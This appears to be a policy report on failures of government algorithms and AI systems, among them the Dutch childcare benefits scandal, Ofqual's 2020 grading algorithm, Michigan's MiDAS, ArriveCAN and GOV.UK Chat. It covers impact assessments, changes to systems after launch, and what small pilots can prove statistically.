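The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance, and for years it wrongly treated thousands of them as fraudsters. It used a risk model that scored applications, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for checking. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

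The worst damage came from what the tax office did once it suspected someone, though the model was also part of the problem. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022), a report by members of the Dutch parliament, the office had since 2006 stopped payments on suspicion and only then asked parents for information. It made many mistakes in handling these cases. Without the allowance, parents often could not use childcare at all. Many also had to repay everything they had received, even for small errors in their paperwork.

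Sandra Palmen, the lawyer who coordinated legal questions in the benefits office, gave the internal warning in a memo about a fraud investigation known as CAF 11. The office had stopped the allowance of about 300 parents in that investigation. Palmen wrote that this was unlawful and that the parents should get compensation, according to the Curaçao Chronicle's *NL finance ministry had signal that critical memo in allowance scandal*.

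- **2006:** The tax office begins to stop allowances on suspicion.
- **7 March 2017:** The Council of State, the highest administrative court, rules that the office has broken the law on allowances.
- **March 2017:** Palmen writes the memo.
- **December 2020:** A parliamentary inquiry reports on the affair, and the government resigns the following month.
- **September 2021:** The accounting firm PwC completes a reconstruction of what happened to the memo.

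How far up the memo went is still disputed. The finance ministry confirmed receiving a "signal" that somebody might have deliberately made the memo disappear. But PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo Palmen'* (2021) quotes a 2020 note in which an official wrote that the benefits office had rejected the March 2017 proposal. The note is brief and was written three years later, but if it is right, the office considered the advice before turning it down. Dutch newspapers reported that officials also discussed the memo at the top of the ministry in 2019, and PwC found no support for the claim that the state secretary took part. The benefits office therefore probably decided not to act on the warning, but the evidence about the ministers is much weaker.

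In the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Parlementaire ondervraging kinderopvangtoeslag* (2022), the state secretary agreed that much misery could have been avoided if the office had done more in March 2017. The memo came too late to prevent the harm to the 300 parents, and acting on it could only have shortened that harm. But it came early enough to prevent harm to parents whose payments the office stopped afterwards.

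Palmen's warning was also narrower than the scandal. It dealt with how the office had treated one group of parents, and the accounts of it mention neither the risk model nor nationality. Dutch News' *Ministers face fresh accusations of misleading MPs over child benefit scandal* (2021) notes that many of the affected families had dual nationality. Someone had to measure whether the model referred foreigners more often, which is a question about unequal error. Acting on the memo would have stopped the unlawful treatment of the people the model selected but might not have changed how it selected them, so better assessment and better decisions were both necessary.

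Palmen, who wrote the warning, gained the power to act on it in December 2024, when she became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents, according to Dutch News' *Former civil servant takes over child benefit scandal portfolio* (2024). Despite her own experience with such memos, she still depended on others to pass them on. In September 2025, staff at the benefits service wrote an internal memo warning that affected parents were not receiving all the relevant documents from their files. De Kruif reports in *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet* that the ministry told the broadcaster RTL this memo had "never reached" Palmen.

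### England's exam grades in 2020

The British government cancelled the summer exams in England on 18 March 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the qualifications regulator, had to find another way to award A levels, the exams that decide most university places, and GCSEs, which students take at about 16. Ofqual's *Equalities report 2021* (2021) explains that, for each subject, schools submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and a ranking of the students within each grade.

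Teachers' estimates tend to be generous, and the government wanted grades to remain comparable with earlier years, so Ofqual used an algorithm. It took the grades that a school's students had achieved in the subject in recent years and adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse than their predecessors in earlier exams. It then assigned the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking of students. In a large class, the teacher's estimate of a student's grade did not affect the result.

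Suppose a school has 20 students in a subject and nobody there has received the top grade in recent years. If this year's group looks similar on paper, the algorithm predicts no top grade for it either. An exceptional student ranked first can still get only the best grade that the school's history allows. That student may lose a university place even if the algorithm predicts the school's average exactly.

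Ofqual knew from its own tests that the algorithm would get individual grades wrong. It tried several versions on the students of 2019, whose real exam grades it could compare with the predictions. Teachers had not ranked those students, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks. This assumed that teachers would put everyone in the right order, which made the algorithm look more accurate than it would be in use. Even with this advantage, the algorithm gave many students a different grade from the one they had earned. Students taking several subjects were also more likely to get at least one wrong grade. If an algorithm gets 70% of grades right and its errors are independent, only 34% of students with three A levels get all three grades right (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

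Small classes needed separate treatment because the past results of three or four students are a poor guide to how the next three or four will do. Ofqual's account of the method, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, has a section on this. Ofqual used the teachers' grades for the smallest classes and combined them with the prediction for somewhat larger ones. This was statistically reasonable, but teachers' grades were generous on average, so students in small classes, which are more common in private schools, had an advantage.

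Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reports that the reductions from teachers' grades were similar across social groups. They were larger for better-off students at the two highest grades and larger for poorer students at lower grades. This is evidence against a large overall bias by social class, though the reductions at lower grades could still have hurt poorer students who needed a middling grade to get into university. Ofqual's equality tests also don't answer the complaint of the exceptional student, because they compared groups, and an algorithm can treat every group alike and still be unfair to individuals.

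- **March 2020:** The government cancels the exams and asks for calculated grades.
- **July 2020:** Parliament's Education Committee warns that the system could disadvantage some groups and asks Ofqual to publish the details of its model.
- **13 August 2020:** Students receive their A-level results, with nearly 40% of grades lower than their teachers had submitted. Ofqual publishes its method and tests on the same day.
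- **17 August 2020:** After protests, Ofqual and the government withdraw the calculated grades.

Students then received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). Nobody's grade fell because of the change, but the results lost the comparability with earlier years that had justified the algorithm.

This is a less clear case of an ignored warning than Robodebt. Ofqual knew about the errors and tried to limit them. It judged them acceptable in exchange for consistent standards, but many students, parents and politicians disagreed as soon as they saw the results. Ofqual had foreseen the error rate and the problem of small classes, but it seems to have underestimated how unfair people would find it that a school's past results could limit a student's grade. Publishing the tests in July would have given the public a chance to object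 before anyone's university place depended on the grades.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to detect suspected fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. For a time, MiDAS also decided cases. Bridge Michigan reports that the state had designed it to operate without human oversight. According to lawsuits against the agency, one of MiDAS's methods resembled Robodebt's. It spread a person's wages evenly over a quarter of the year and then treated weeks without reported income as evidence of fraud.

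A state review found that 93% of the computer's fraud findings were wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017). In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported on a further review of about 28,000 cases from 2013 to 2015. The agency had reversed 47.5% of those it examined that year. Staff appear to have played some part in these cases. If so, human involvement was associated with far fewer errors, but nearly half of the findings were still wrong. The two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways.

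The public accounts of these errors describe no test of the fraud findings before launch, though there may have been one. State auditors had criticised the agency at least five times since 2011, but the known criticisms concern matters such as its pursuit of employers who owed money. They point to poor management in general and gave no specific warning that the program would accuse innocent people. On this evidence, nobody properly assessed Michigan's system before launch. Checking a few hundred old cases by hand would have been enough to detect an error rate of 93%.

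The lack of documents also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, because nobody can be shown to have ignored a warning that was never written down. In Australia, officials had put their objections in writing, so investigators could establish who deleted which sentence and when. Bridge Michigan reports that 40,000 people were wrongly flagged and that the state paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit.

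### The defence that officials receive many warnings

Officials accused of ignoring a warning often reply that they receive warnings all the time. Lawyers point out risks in most proposals, and people who dislike a policy tend to find legal problems with it. Suppose a government considers 500 proposals a year, each of which draws a written objection, and ten of them later fail badly. An inquiry into any of the ten will find a memo that predicted the failure, but a minister who heeded every memo would also have stopped 490 acceptable proposals. Hindsight bias makes the correct memos look much more striking than they did among the other 490.

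This is partly true even of Robodebt. The package was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services ministries that year. Income averaging had been in use for three decades with few complaints. Human Services staff had read one section of the Social Security Act as permitting it, and the department's lawyers reportedly thought the existing right of appeal was enough to deal with inaccurate debts. Social Services also weakened its own message. After Human Services complained about the tone, Whitecross cut the warning that the proposal "fundamentally changes the assessment of income" and left a milder remark that it would involve legislative change.

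But we can judge a warning without knowing the outcome by looking at what its recipients did at the time. People who think an objection is mistaken usually argue against it. Staff at Human Services drafted such a reply, claiming that averaging was consistent with debt policy and needed no new law. Withnell did not use it, and instead removed the references to averaging and new legislation from the draft brief. The warning can't have been lost among many others, because he had to have noticed it to remove what it objected to.

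How long a warning takes to check also matters. Officials can reasonably set aside a vague worry that would take a year to investigate. Human Services told its official to hold back a question that a lawyer could have answered in perhaps a few days. The Netherlands' highest administrative court had ruled against the tax office in the same month as Palmen's memo, so the benefits office had independent confirmation that Palmen was probably right. The defence is strongest for Ofqual, which faced objections to every available method, including the teachers' grades it ended up using.

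Nobody can reliably tell in advance which warnings are correct, so it makes sense to have rules that apply to all of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new budget proposal state whether the law must change for it to be carried out lawfully, apart from any change needed to authorise the spending. It also recommended that any legal advice on that point go with the proposal to other departments and to Cabinet, with a note of whether the Australian Government Solicitor agrees. Under another of its recommendations, the Department of Social Services would finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it did not.

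Under these rules, the advice of 18 December 2014 would have been attached to the paper that the Cabinet committee approved in March. Human Services could still have said that the advice concerned an earlier version of the scheme, as Social Services later told the Ombudsman. But ministers would have seen the word "smoothing" and could have asked what had replaced it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process. The recommendations require people to pass on a warning and answer it, but not to judge whether it is right.

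## Systems that changed after they were assessed

Even if an assessment is accurate and managers act on every warning, it may be of little use a year later because the system has changed. An assessment covers one version of the software, used for one purpose by a certain number of people, and officials often change all three after launch. The information the system relies on can also change, even when the software does not.

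### Four kinds of change

A new model or software release can break things that used to work, even if it is better on average. If a chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and its replacement answers 920, the new model may have corrected 60 wrong answers and introduced 40 new errors. If most of those 40 errors concern one benefit, the people who claim it now get worse help, and developers will notice only if they compare the two versions question by question. Fairness results also become outdated when a model changes. Once the Department for Work and Pensions retrains its Universal Credit model, the July 2025 analysis will describe a model that is no longer in use.

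A system's remit widens when it takes on new subjects, new kinds of case or a new service. In 2025, New York City extended its MyCity chatbot from business rules to general city information. Good test results on business rules would have been a poor guide to how the chatbot would perform on the new subjects.

Rare faults matter more as a service gains users. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 questions, a pilot with 2,500 questions has a 78% chance of never producing it (0.9999²⁵⁰⁰), but a service that answers a million questions will produce it about 100 times. Later users may also differ from the pilot's volunteers.

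Finally, source content can go out of date. The Government Digital Service (GDS) limits this risk for GOV.UK Chat by sending each page to the chatbot's search index whenever someone publishes or updates it, but the chatbot is still only about as current as the website. The ideal answers in a test set can also go out of date. If the income limit for a benefit rises and nobody corrects the ideal answer, a chatbot will score higher for giving the old limit than the new one.

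Outsiders often cannot tell whether a system has changed. When America.gov refused to answer a question about the 2020 election that it had answered a day earlier, journalists could not determine whether anyone had altered its settings.

### GOV.UK Chat's record and its launch

The public record of GOV.UK Chat describes a much smaller project than the one GDS launched seven months later.

| | Transparency record, October 2025 | Launch, May 2026 |
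|---|---|---|
| Users | At most 2,000 | Open to an app with 563,000 registered users |
| Duration | Four weeks | No end date announced |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4, in a version dated 14 May 2025 | Claude, version not announced |
| Checks mentioned | DPIA, Secure by Design review and IT Health Check, all from September 2025 | Safety checks with the AI Security Institute and others, no dates given |

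The app had about 280 times as many registered users as the chatbot's register entry allowed for, though many of them may never open the chatbot. After the launch, the entry still listed no update since 7 October 2025 and described the chatbot as a four-week test, after which "access to the tool will be removed". GDS may have repeated its DPIA before opening the chatbot to everyone, but the entry does not indicate that it did.

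GDS ran a soft launch as a step between 2,000 users and half a million, which was a sensible way to test a larger scale. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions during the soft launch. With 15,000 questions, GDS had a 78% chance of seeing the one-in-10,000 fault at least once. But if every registered user asked as many questions as these early users did, there would be more than a million questions, and about 108 people would encounter the fault.

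GDS wrote that the chatbot was performing at "the same level" as in the pilot, but gave no figures and did not say which measure it meant. The soft launch also reached only people who came across the chatbot on their own, whereas the government now hopes to attract people who would otherwise phone. According to Trendall, the technology department said that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and that up to half of these are about questions the chatbot could handle. People who phone may be less comfortable with an app, or have more complicated problems, than those who tried the chatbot unprompted. The October record mentions "reducing reliance on traditional channels" only as a general benefit, with no estimate that GDS could later check.

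GDS plans to add features, explore a version for the GOV.UK website, and give better support to people who need to contact a department directly. Each change would bring in new users or tasks that the 2025 assessments did not cover.

### The ArriveCAN update of June 2022

Travellers to Canada used the ArriveCAN app and website to submit travel and health information during the pandemic. The Canada Border Services Agency launched ArriveCAN in April 2020 on behalf of the Public Health Agency. In the summer of 2022, travellers who were not fully vaccinated had to quarantine for 14 days. ArriveCAN used the information and documents travellers submitted to work out who was exempt.

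The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2021), released on the government's open data portal in October 2021, covered the ArriveCAN software that reads scanned proofs of vaccination. Its main reassurance, quoted in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023), was that if the app failed to recognise a document, a border officer would inspect it by hand, so the effect would be "both reversible and brief in duration." This helped keep the rating at Level 2 out of 4.

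Eight months later, on 28 June 2022, the border agency released version 3.0, which contained an error in ordinary software, not in a machine learning model. It affected people in the following way:

1. A traveller with an Apple device selects who is coming on the trip, saves the form and finishes it later.
2. The app fails to calculate whether the traveller is exempt from quarantine, so that field keeps its default value, "false".
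3. At the border, an officer opens the traveller's file in a separate program. This program makes its own calculation and correctly shows an exemption, so the officer lets the traveller through.
4. The field in ArriveCAN would change only if the officer changed something in the file. The officer sees nothing wrong, so it stays "false".
5. ArriveCAN tells the traveller to quarantine and report on their health, or risk a fine of up to C$5,000. Public health staff, who receive the same false value, may phone anyone who does not respond.

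About 10,200 people received these messages. The border agency identified the error on 14 July and fixed it on 20 July, and the Public Health Agency emailed those affected on 26 July. Someone who arrived on 28 June and obeyed the instruction would have completed the full 14 days before the government knew about the error, so the effect on that person was neither brief nor reversible.

The Public Health Agency's assessors had considered that the ArriveCAN app might be wrong about a traveller, but relied on an officer to correct the error. The officers made the right decision, but it never reached the part of the system that sent the messages, so the safeguard failed. For human review to work, the system must also carry out the reviewer's decision. The commissioner's remedy was that no harmful step should follow unless an identifiable person has actively chosen it, for example by selecting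 an option or signing a form.

The update may have created this weakness or only exposed it. If officers' decisions already failed to reach the app in October 2021, the assessment was wrong from the start, and nobody noticed until the app made an error that officers could not see.

### What the investigators found about testing

The border agency told the Privacy Commissioner that it had run over 1,800 test cases for version 3.0 before release, plus over 2,700 regression tests, which check that an update has not broken existing functions. None of these tests caught the error. The agency argued that no developer can find every fault in advance, and that "reasonableness cannot be equated to perfection."

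The commissioner agreed with that but still found that the agency had broken the Privacy Act, because it had not taken all reasonable steps to keep the information accurate. The agency had not shown that the conditions for the error were unusual, and saving a form to finish later is ordinary behaviour. The commissioner expected the agency to start from the worst mistakes the app could make, such as wrongly ordering someone to quarantine, and to test thoroughly for errors that could cause them.

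The agency had also prepared for complaints about this mistake two months before the update, but had not made sure its tests would catch it. Since at least April 2022, its contact page had offered a form for fully vaccinated people who were receiving quarantine messages. From May, telephone staff told those who called to ignore the messages and explain their situation to the public health officer who would call them.

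The Auditor General of Canada's *Report 1—ArriveCAN* (2024) found a wider problem. The border agency released 177 versions of ArriveCAN between April 2020 and October 2022, of which 25 contained substantial changes. The auditors looked for evidence of user testing for each of these 25:

| Evidence of user testing | Major releases |
|---|---|
| Complete results | 3 |
| A method, but incomplete results | 10 |
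| None | 12 |

The Auditor General used version 3.0 to illustrate the danger but did not report which of the three groups it belonged to. The table does not necessarily contradict the agency's count of test cases, because scripted checks differ from tests with users, who are more likely to do things the script's author did not think of, such as putting the phone away halfway through a form.

Some of the evidence may be lost. The Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *Canada Border Services Agency (Re)* (2026) found that the project team had discussed development and testing on the messaging platform Slack. These messages were permanently deleted in May 2023 without a documented review of their contents.

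The government kept changing its pandemic border rules, often every 30 or 60 days, and the agency's best defence was that this had "forced compromises" in its usual practices. The commissioner accepted that argument for the early months of the crisis but not for an update released more than two years after launch. The agency had not pointed to any new border rule that led to the error.

The slow detection is easier to excuse. The error affected 0.5% of submissions, and the commissioner accepted that monitoring the overall numbers would probably not have revealed it. Comparing the two programs' records might have. For each affected traveller, one program recorded an exemption and the other did not, so a comparison would have found more than 400 contradictions a day on average. The agency instead learned of the error from travellers' complaints, which took more than two weeks.

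The border agency disagreed with the commissioner's finding and at first refused to correct the false entries. It argued that the border measures had ended and that it no longer used the data and would delete it after two years. The commissioner worried that another government body might still rely on the entries, for instance to issue fines. On 30 May 2023, the day the commissioner's special report went to Parliament, the agency announced that it had corrected the entries.

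### What the rules require after launch

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to complete the algorithmic impact assessment twice before launch, once at the start of the design and again when the system is ready. They must then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change, because risks are "difficult to fully anticipate" during development. The form has grown from 85 questions in 2024 to 106, so a department that updates an old assessment also has to answer questions that weren't on the earlier form. The Secretariat also requires departments to monitor a system's results and publish information on its effectiveness.

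The European Union will require a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 27*, which gives the rule as adopted in 2024, requires a public body to describe how and how often it will use the system, whom this may affect, the specific risks to them, and the plans for human oversight and complaints. The body must later update this information if it "considers" that something has changed.

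The table compares these rules with the four kinds of change. The Canadian column draws on examples in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which are not a complete list.

| Change | New assessment in Canada? | Update in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| New model or release | Yes if it upgrades the system's analysis, no for maintenance and security patches | If it changes the risks |
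| Wider remit | Yes | Yes, because the use has changed |
| More users | Yes if they are a different population, while growth alone is not on the list | Arguably, because the frequency of use has changed |
| Outdated source content | Not on the list | If it changes the risks |

The Canadian distinction between upgrades and maintenance is practical, since nobody could repeat the whole assessment for each of 177 releases. But the ArriveCAN error came from a fault in how the app saved a form, and a change of that kind could easily be classed as maintenance. A department that followed the current guide fully might still not reassess such an update. Testing and monitoring have to catch these errors, because completing a questionnaire does not involve running the software.

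The Canadian rules largely exclude public chatbots. The directive covers systems that make or support decisions about people, including pilots that affect real clients, but the guide lists a chatbot that directs people to government websites as out of scope. A Canadian equivalent of GOV.UK Chat could therefore grow from 2,000 users to half a million without the assessment the directive requires, although other privacy and security rules would still apply.

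The weakness of the European rule is that it requires an update only if the user "considers" that something has changed. A public body that does not monitor its system has little reason to think anything has, so careless users may feel less need to update than careful ones.

The European duty has also not started yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main obligations for this group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Systems already in use on that date will be covered only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. Until then, a benefits office could apply an old model to many more claimants without triggering the rules, because that would not change the model's design. It would have to comply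 earlier if it significantly redesigned the model, even to make it fairer. It is reasonable to postpone rules that nobody can yet apply, but the exemption for unchanged systems gives public bodies a reason to delay improvements.

### Whether governments follow the rules

The Canadian department responsible for Employment Insurance reassessed its model when the model went into continuing use, as the directive requires, but it has published no error rate. Departments must publish information on "effectiveness and efficiency" but not specifically an error rate, so a department can arguably comply with figures that do not measure mistakes.

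In the UK, GOV.UK Chat's outdated entry is at least an entry. The Home Office's two asylum tools went into general use without one.

New York City's progress has had the closest outside scrutiny. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller made three recommendations on how the city should govern AI. Smart Cities Dive reports that a follow-up audit of 27 August 2026 found all three only partially implemented. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), which also ran the MyCity chatbot, had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools, its procedures for data quality, or its arrangements for monitoring accuracy and bias. OTI had expected to release new or updated policy documents "imminently", according to its *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (October 2025).

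New York City has made some progress. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) mentions a steering committee, preliminary guidance on generative AI and an early risk assessment process. But agencies take part in that process voluntarily or as a consultation, and they decide for themselves what to report to the city's list of AI tools, which is still incomplete. The city replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools. A longer list is useful, but it does not show that anyone has checked whether the listed tools still work.

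The law required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to evaluate the risks of the city's tools and handle complaints from the public. By early September, the city had set aside money for six positions but announced nothing further. As long as risk assessments remain voluntary, a city agency can extend a tool to new subjects without reassessing it, as OTI did with MyCity.

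## How far a pilot can be trusted as evidence

Officials usually run a pilot with a few hundred people to predict what will happen when everyone uses the system. That prediction can be wrong, just as a written assessment can, but it usually looks more convincing because it comes from real people doing real work. How much trust it deserves depends on how closely the pilot resembled later use and how many cases someone checked.

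### What makes a pilot representative

A pilot is representative if it matches full deployment in everything that could change the result. It needs the same kinds of users and cases, the same stakes, the same amount of support, and enough time for problems to appear.

Pilot users often differ from other staff because pilots rely on volunteers. Suppose 30% of a department's staff volunteer to try a drafting tool and save 30 minutes a day with it, while the other 70% would save only 10. The pilot would show a saving of 30 minutes, but the average after a full rollout would be 16 (0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10). In an answer published by France's Assemblée nationale, the government described its AI experiments as small in scale and carried out with volunteer staff. It presented them as a way to measure shorter delays and better replies to the public, but they can measure these effects only for people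 who wanted the tool. Managers can also limit who takes part. DWP's Copilot trial concentrated on central office staff (Markson, 2026, *Copilot trial*), so its results are a poor guide to what jobcentre staff would gain.

Members of the public also select themselves into pilots. GOV.UK Chat is available only in a smartphone app. When a reader of the launch announcement asked what people without a smartphone should do, the Government Digital Service (GDS) referred them to the ordinary website. If GDS adds the chatbot to that website, as it is considering, the tests in the app will not have covered people without smartphones.

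The mix of cases can also change. GDS recruited people from business pages for its first public pilot of the chatbot, but demand in the soft launch was strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits. A chatbot that explains company registration well may be bad at explaining which illnesses a driver has to report.

Stakes matter because a wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. If a chatbot gives the wrong income limit for a benefit, a person who turns down a job because of that answer loses money, but a person trying the chatbot out of curiosity may never notice the error. A pilot used mostly by curious people can therefore have a realistic error rate and still produce almost no complaints.

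Support is normally better in a pilot than afterwards. In the Home Office's asylum pilot, specialists screened every AI summary before a decision-maker saw it, but after the rollout they checked only a small sample. Participants in a pilot may also have a project team to call when something looks wrong.

Short pilots miss whatever happens rarely or once a year. The test of GOV.UK Chat in the app lasted four weeks, around October 2025. UK benefit rates usually change in April, so the test could not show whether the chatbot would keep quoting the old rates after a change.

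Even a well-matched pilot can mislead if the participants record the results themselves. The asylum decision-makers with the summarising tool logged 334 cases, or about three each. If they decided more cases than that, the log covers only a selection, and people may be more likely to log a case in which the tool helped. The comparison group also logged about three cases each, so the selection does not obviously favour the tool, but there is no record of what happened in any unlogged cases.

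Most of these differences make a system look better than it will be in general use. A few make it look worse, since people in a short pilot may not have learned to use the tool well, and developers may fix its faults before launch. Officials could make a pilot's published results much more useful by stating which conditions will change at launch and whether they expect the results to improve or worsen.

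### What a clean record proves about rare harms

A pilot can be perfectly representative and still too small. If harm occurs in a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent of each other, the chance that *n* cases contain no harm at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often ask how large *p* could be before a clean record becomes a surprise, which they conventionally set at a chance of 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

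The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. This shortcut is known as the rule of three.

Home Office reviewers attributed no faulty decision in the summarising pilot to the tool. But even if they had checked all 334 logged cases and found no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.9% (3 ÷ 334), or 900 wrongly decided claims in every 100,000. The true rate might be zero, but 334 cases are too few to rule out harm on that scale.

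In fact, the reviewers checked only a sample, and the Home Office has not published its size. If they checked 50 decisions, the limit would be about 6%. The limit also rises if reviewers miss harmful cases. If they notice only half of them, it doubles to 3 ÷ (*n* × 0.5), which is 1.8% for 334 cases.

Officials can use the same formula before a pilot to decide how large it has to be:

| Harm rate to rule out | Checked cases needed, all without harm |
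|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

A single harmful case among *n* cases is enough to raise the limit from 3 ÷ *n* to about 4.7 ÷ *n*.

GDS recorded no successes in 508 jailbreak attempts, but that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.6%, or one attempt in 170. Attackers also learn from each other, so later attempts may be more skilful than the ones GDS counted.

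The formula assumes that the checked cases are a random sample of later ones. If a summarising tool goes wrong only in interviews with claimants from one country, and the pilot included none of them, even 30,000 clean cases would be no evidence about those claimants. A case also counts only if somebody checked it for harm. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports that AI tools have summarised more than 150,000 meetings in the probation service, which supervises offenders in the community. If somebody had checked every summary and found no harm, the limit would be one in 50,000. If they had checked only 300 and found none, it would be one in 100, regardless of how many meetings the tools had summarised.

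### Two prototypes that ministers praised

A proof of concept is an even smaller test than a pilot. Developers build a simple version of a tool to find out whether the idea can work at all. DWP began a series of these under its Lighthouse Programme in June 2023, and slides from DWP describe the approach as "test and learn". Two of the tools became well known:

- **A-cubed** searched guidance on Universal Credit for work coaches, the jobcentre staff who advise claimants on finding work.
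- **Aigent** summarised evidence for staff who decide claims for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, so that they could include it in decision letters.

On 21 May 2024, Mel Stride, then the minister in charge of the department, told employers at a London jobcentre that work coaches were getting an AI assistant which "analyses a customer's situation" in a fraction of a second and works out the best next step towards a job. He did not name the tool in the speech, *Breaking new ground on welfare reform*, but the magazine Big Issue identified it as A-cubed when reporting on the speech.

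Two months later, DWP announced in its 2023–24 annual report that it had "rapidly and successfully tested" several generative AI proofs of concept, including Aigent and A-cubed. The report gave no error rate for either and no criterion for success. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* criticised the department at the time for describing its technology and safeguards only in general terms.

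By January 2025 the department had dropped both tools and several others. *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025) puts the total at at least half a dozen prototypes, following a report in The Guardian.

On 5 December 2024 a junior minister, Andrew Western, told an MP that A-cubed had been a successful feasibility test and that the department had stopped using the prototype, as is standard practice (Western (2024), in *Department for Work and Pensions*). The department had since used what it learned to build a new tool, DWP Ask, and would roll it out if further tests went well. A government spokesperson told Toth that proofs of concept are deliberately short and that not all of them are supposed to last.

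This is a reasonable defence for A-cubed. Teams often throw away a prototype and build the final version from scratch, and it is much better to stop a weak tool after a few months than to give it to every jobcentre. Aigent is harder to judge, because neither Western nor the spokesperson named a successor or gave a reason for dropping it.

The word "successfully" is ambiguous. It can mean that the team finished the test and learned something, but in that sense almost every proof of concept succeeds, including one that shows the tool is useless. Readers of an annual report are likely to think it means that the tool worked.

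Stride's description also went further than the test. Researcher Anna Dent obtained details of the test through freedom of information requests (Dent 2025, *DWP AI*). The department had planned for A-cubed to use correspondence with claimants as well as official guidance, but it left the correspondence out of the proof of concept without explaining why. It used the tool at only a few sites and told staff not to enter personal information. A work coach could still have described a claimant's circumstances without giving a name, so Stride's claim was not necessarily false. But the test could not have shown how well the tool works with a claimant's own records, which would be the harder and riskier task.

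Dent learned little about Aigent except that its developers had trained it on redacted data from the department's work on health benefits. She approved of stopping tools that did not perform as hoped, but objected that the public had to find out through information requests. The department has been slow to improve this. The Information Commissioner ruled in ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) that the department could not withhold information about AI tools merely because it intended to enter them in the public register later.

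### Why successful pilots often stay small

Other officials have been franker about the difficulty of moving from a prototype to general use. Toth quotes Laura Gilbert, who led the UK government's AI incubator, which builds tools for departments, on the team's "abundant blockers, frustrations and false starts". She was writing about its work in general, not about A-cubed or Aigent. The incubator had built 22 prototypes by August 2025, and 11 of them had reached the alpha or beta stage, according to GDS's *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2025).

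The Exemplars were a portfolio of AI projects that the government ran partly to learn which ones were worth expanding. Ten months later, GDS concluded that departments could pilot AI well but that moving beyond pilots was "slow and resource intensive". Teams had trouble proving a tool's value early on, buying what they needed and making their data usable. Several departments had also done much the same work in parallel. GDS has therefore decided to concentrate on a few large projects.

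A small pilot also fails to represent full use because it avoids many of these obstacles. Staff can prepare the data for three offices by hand, but not for three hundred. A pilot's costs can mislead for similar reasons. *AI and the public administration* (2026), by the French state's inspectorates for social affairs, finance and administration (IGAS, IGF and IGA), reports that the costs of public AI projects are hard to estimate and often higher than forecast. It also recommends that the government update MAREVA 2, its standard method for evaluating such projects.

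Fewer, larger projects should reduce duplication, but they also make each mistake more serious. A department can quietly drop a prototype used at three sites, but abandoning a national programme that a minister has announced is much harder, so the evidence from its pilot has to be better.

### Sixty-one systems that governments stopped

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab studied automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. They did most of the research in 2020. They asked experts in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand for examples, and searched news reports and official documents for more. They found 61 systems, studied 12 in detail, including Robodebt and Michigan's unemployment fraud system, and interviewed 23 people.

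| Stage at which the system stopped | Number |
|---|---|
| Development | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After full introduction or use | 31 |
| Ban or moratorium in advance | 18 |

Excluding bans, officials stopped 43 systems, of which 31 (72%) were already in use. Outside pressure was common in these 31 cases. Seventeen involved critical media coverage, and a government review or legal challenge contributed to the decision in 18.

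The researchers also recorded why each system stopped. Most had more than one reason.

| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that it worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
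| Other | 5 |
| The supplier withdrew it | 3 |

Doubts about whether a system worked were more than twice as common as official concern about privacy or bias. Effectiveness is what a pilot should be best at testing, yet many systems reached full use before officials stopped them.

Pilots may catch a much larger share of bad systems than the fifth shown in the table (9 out of 43). Redden and colleagues looked for what was easily accessible to the public, and a cancelled pilot rarely makes the news. Without freedom of information requests, outsiders would have learned very little about the end of A-cubed and Aigent. There may be hundreds of failed pilots that nobody outside government has heard of. The sample is also lopsided, with 32 of the 61 systems in policing and law, many of them for facial recognition, and it predates government chatbots.

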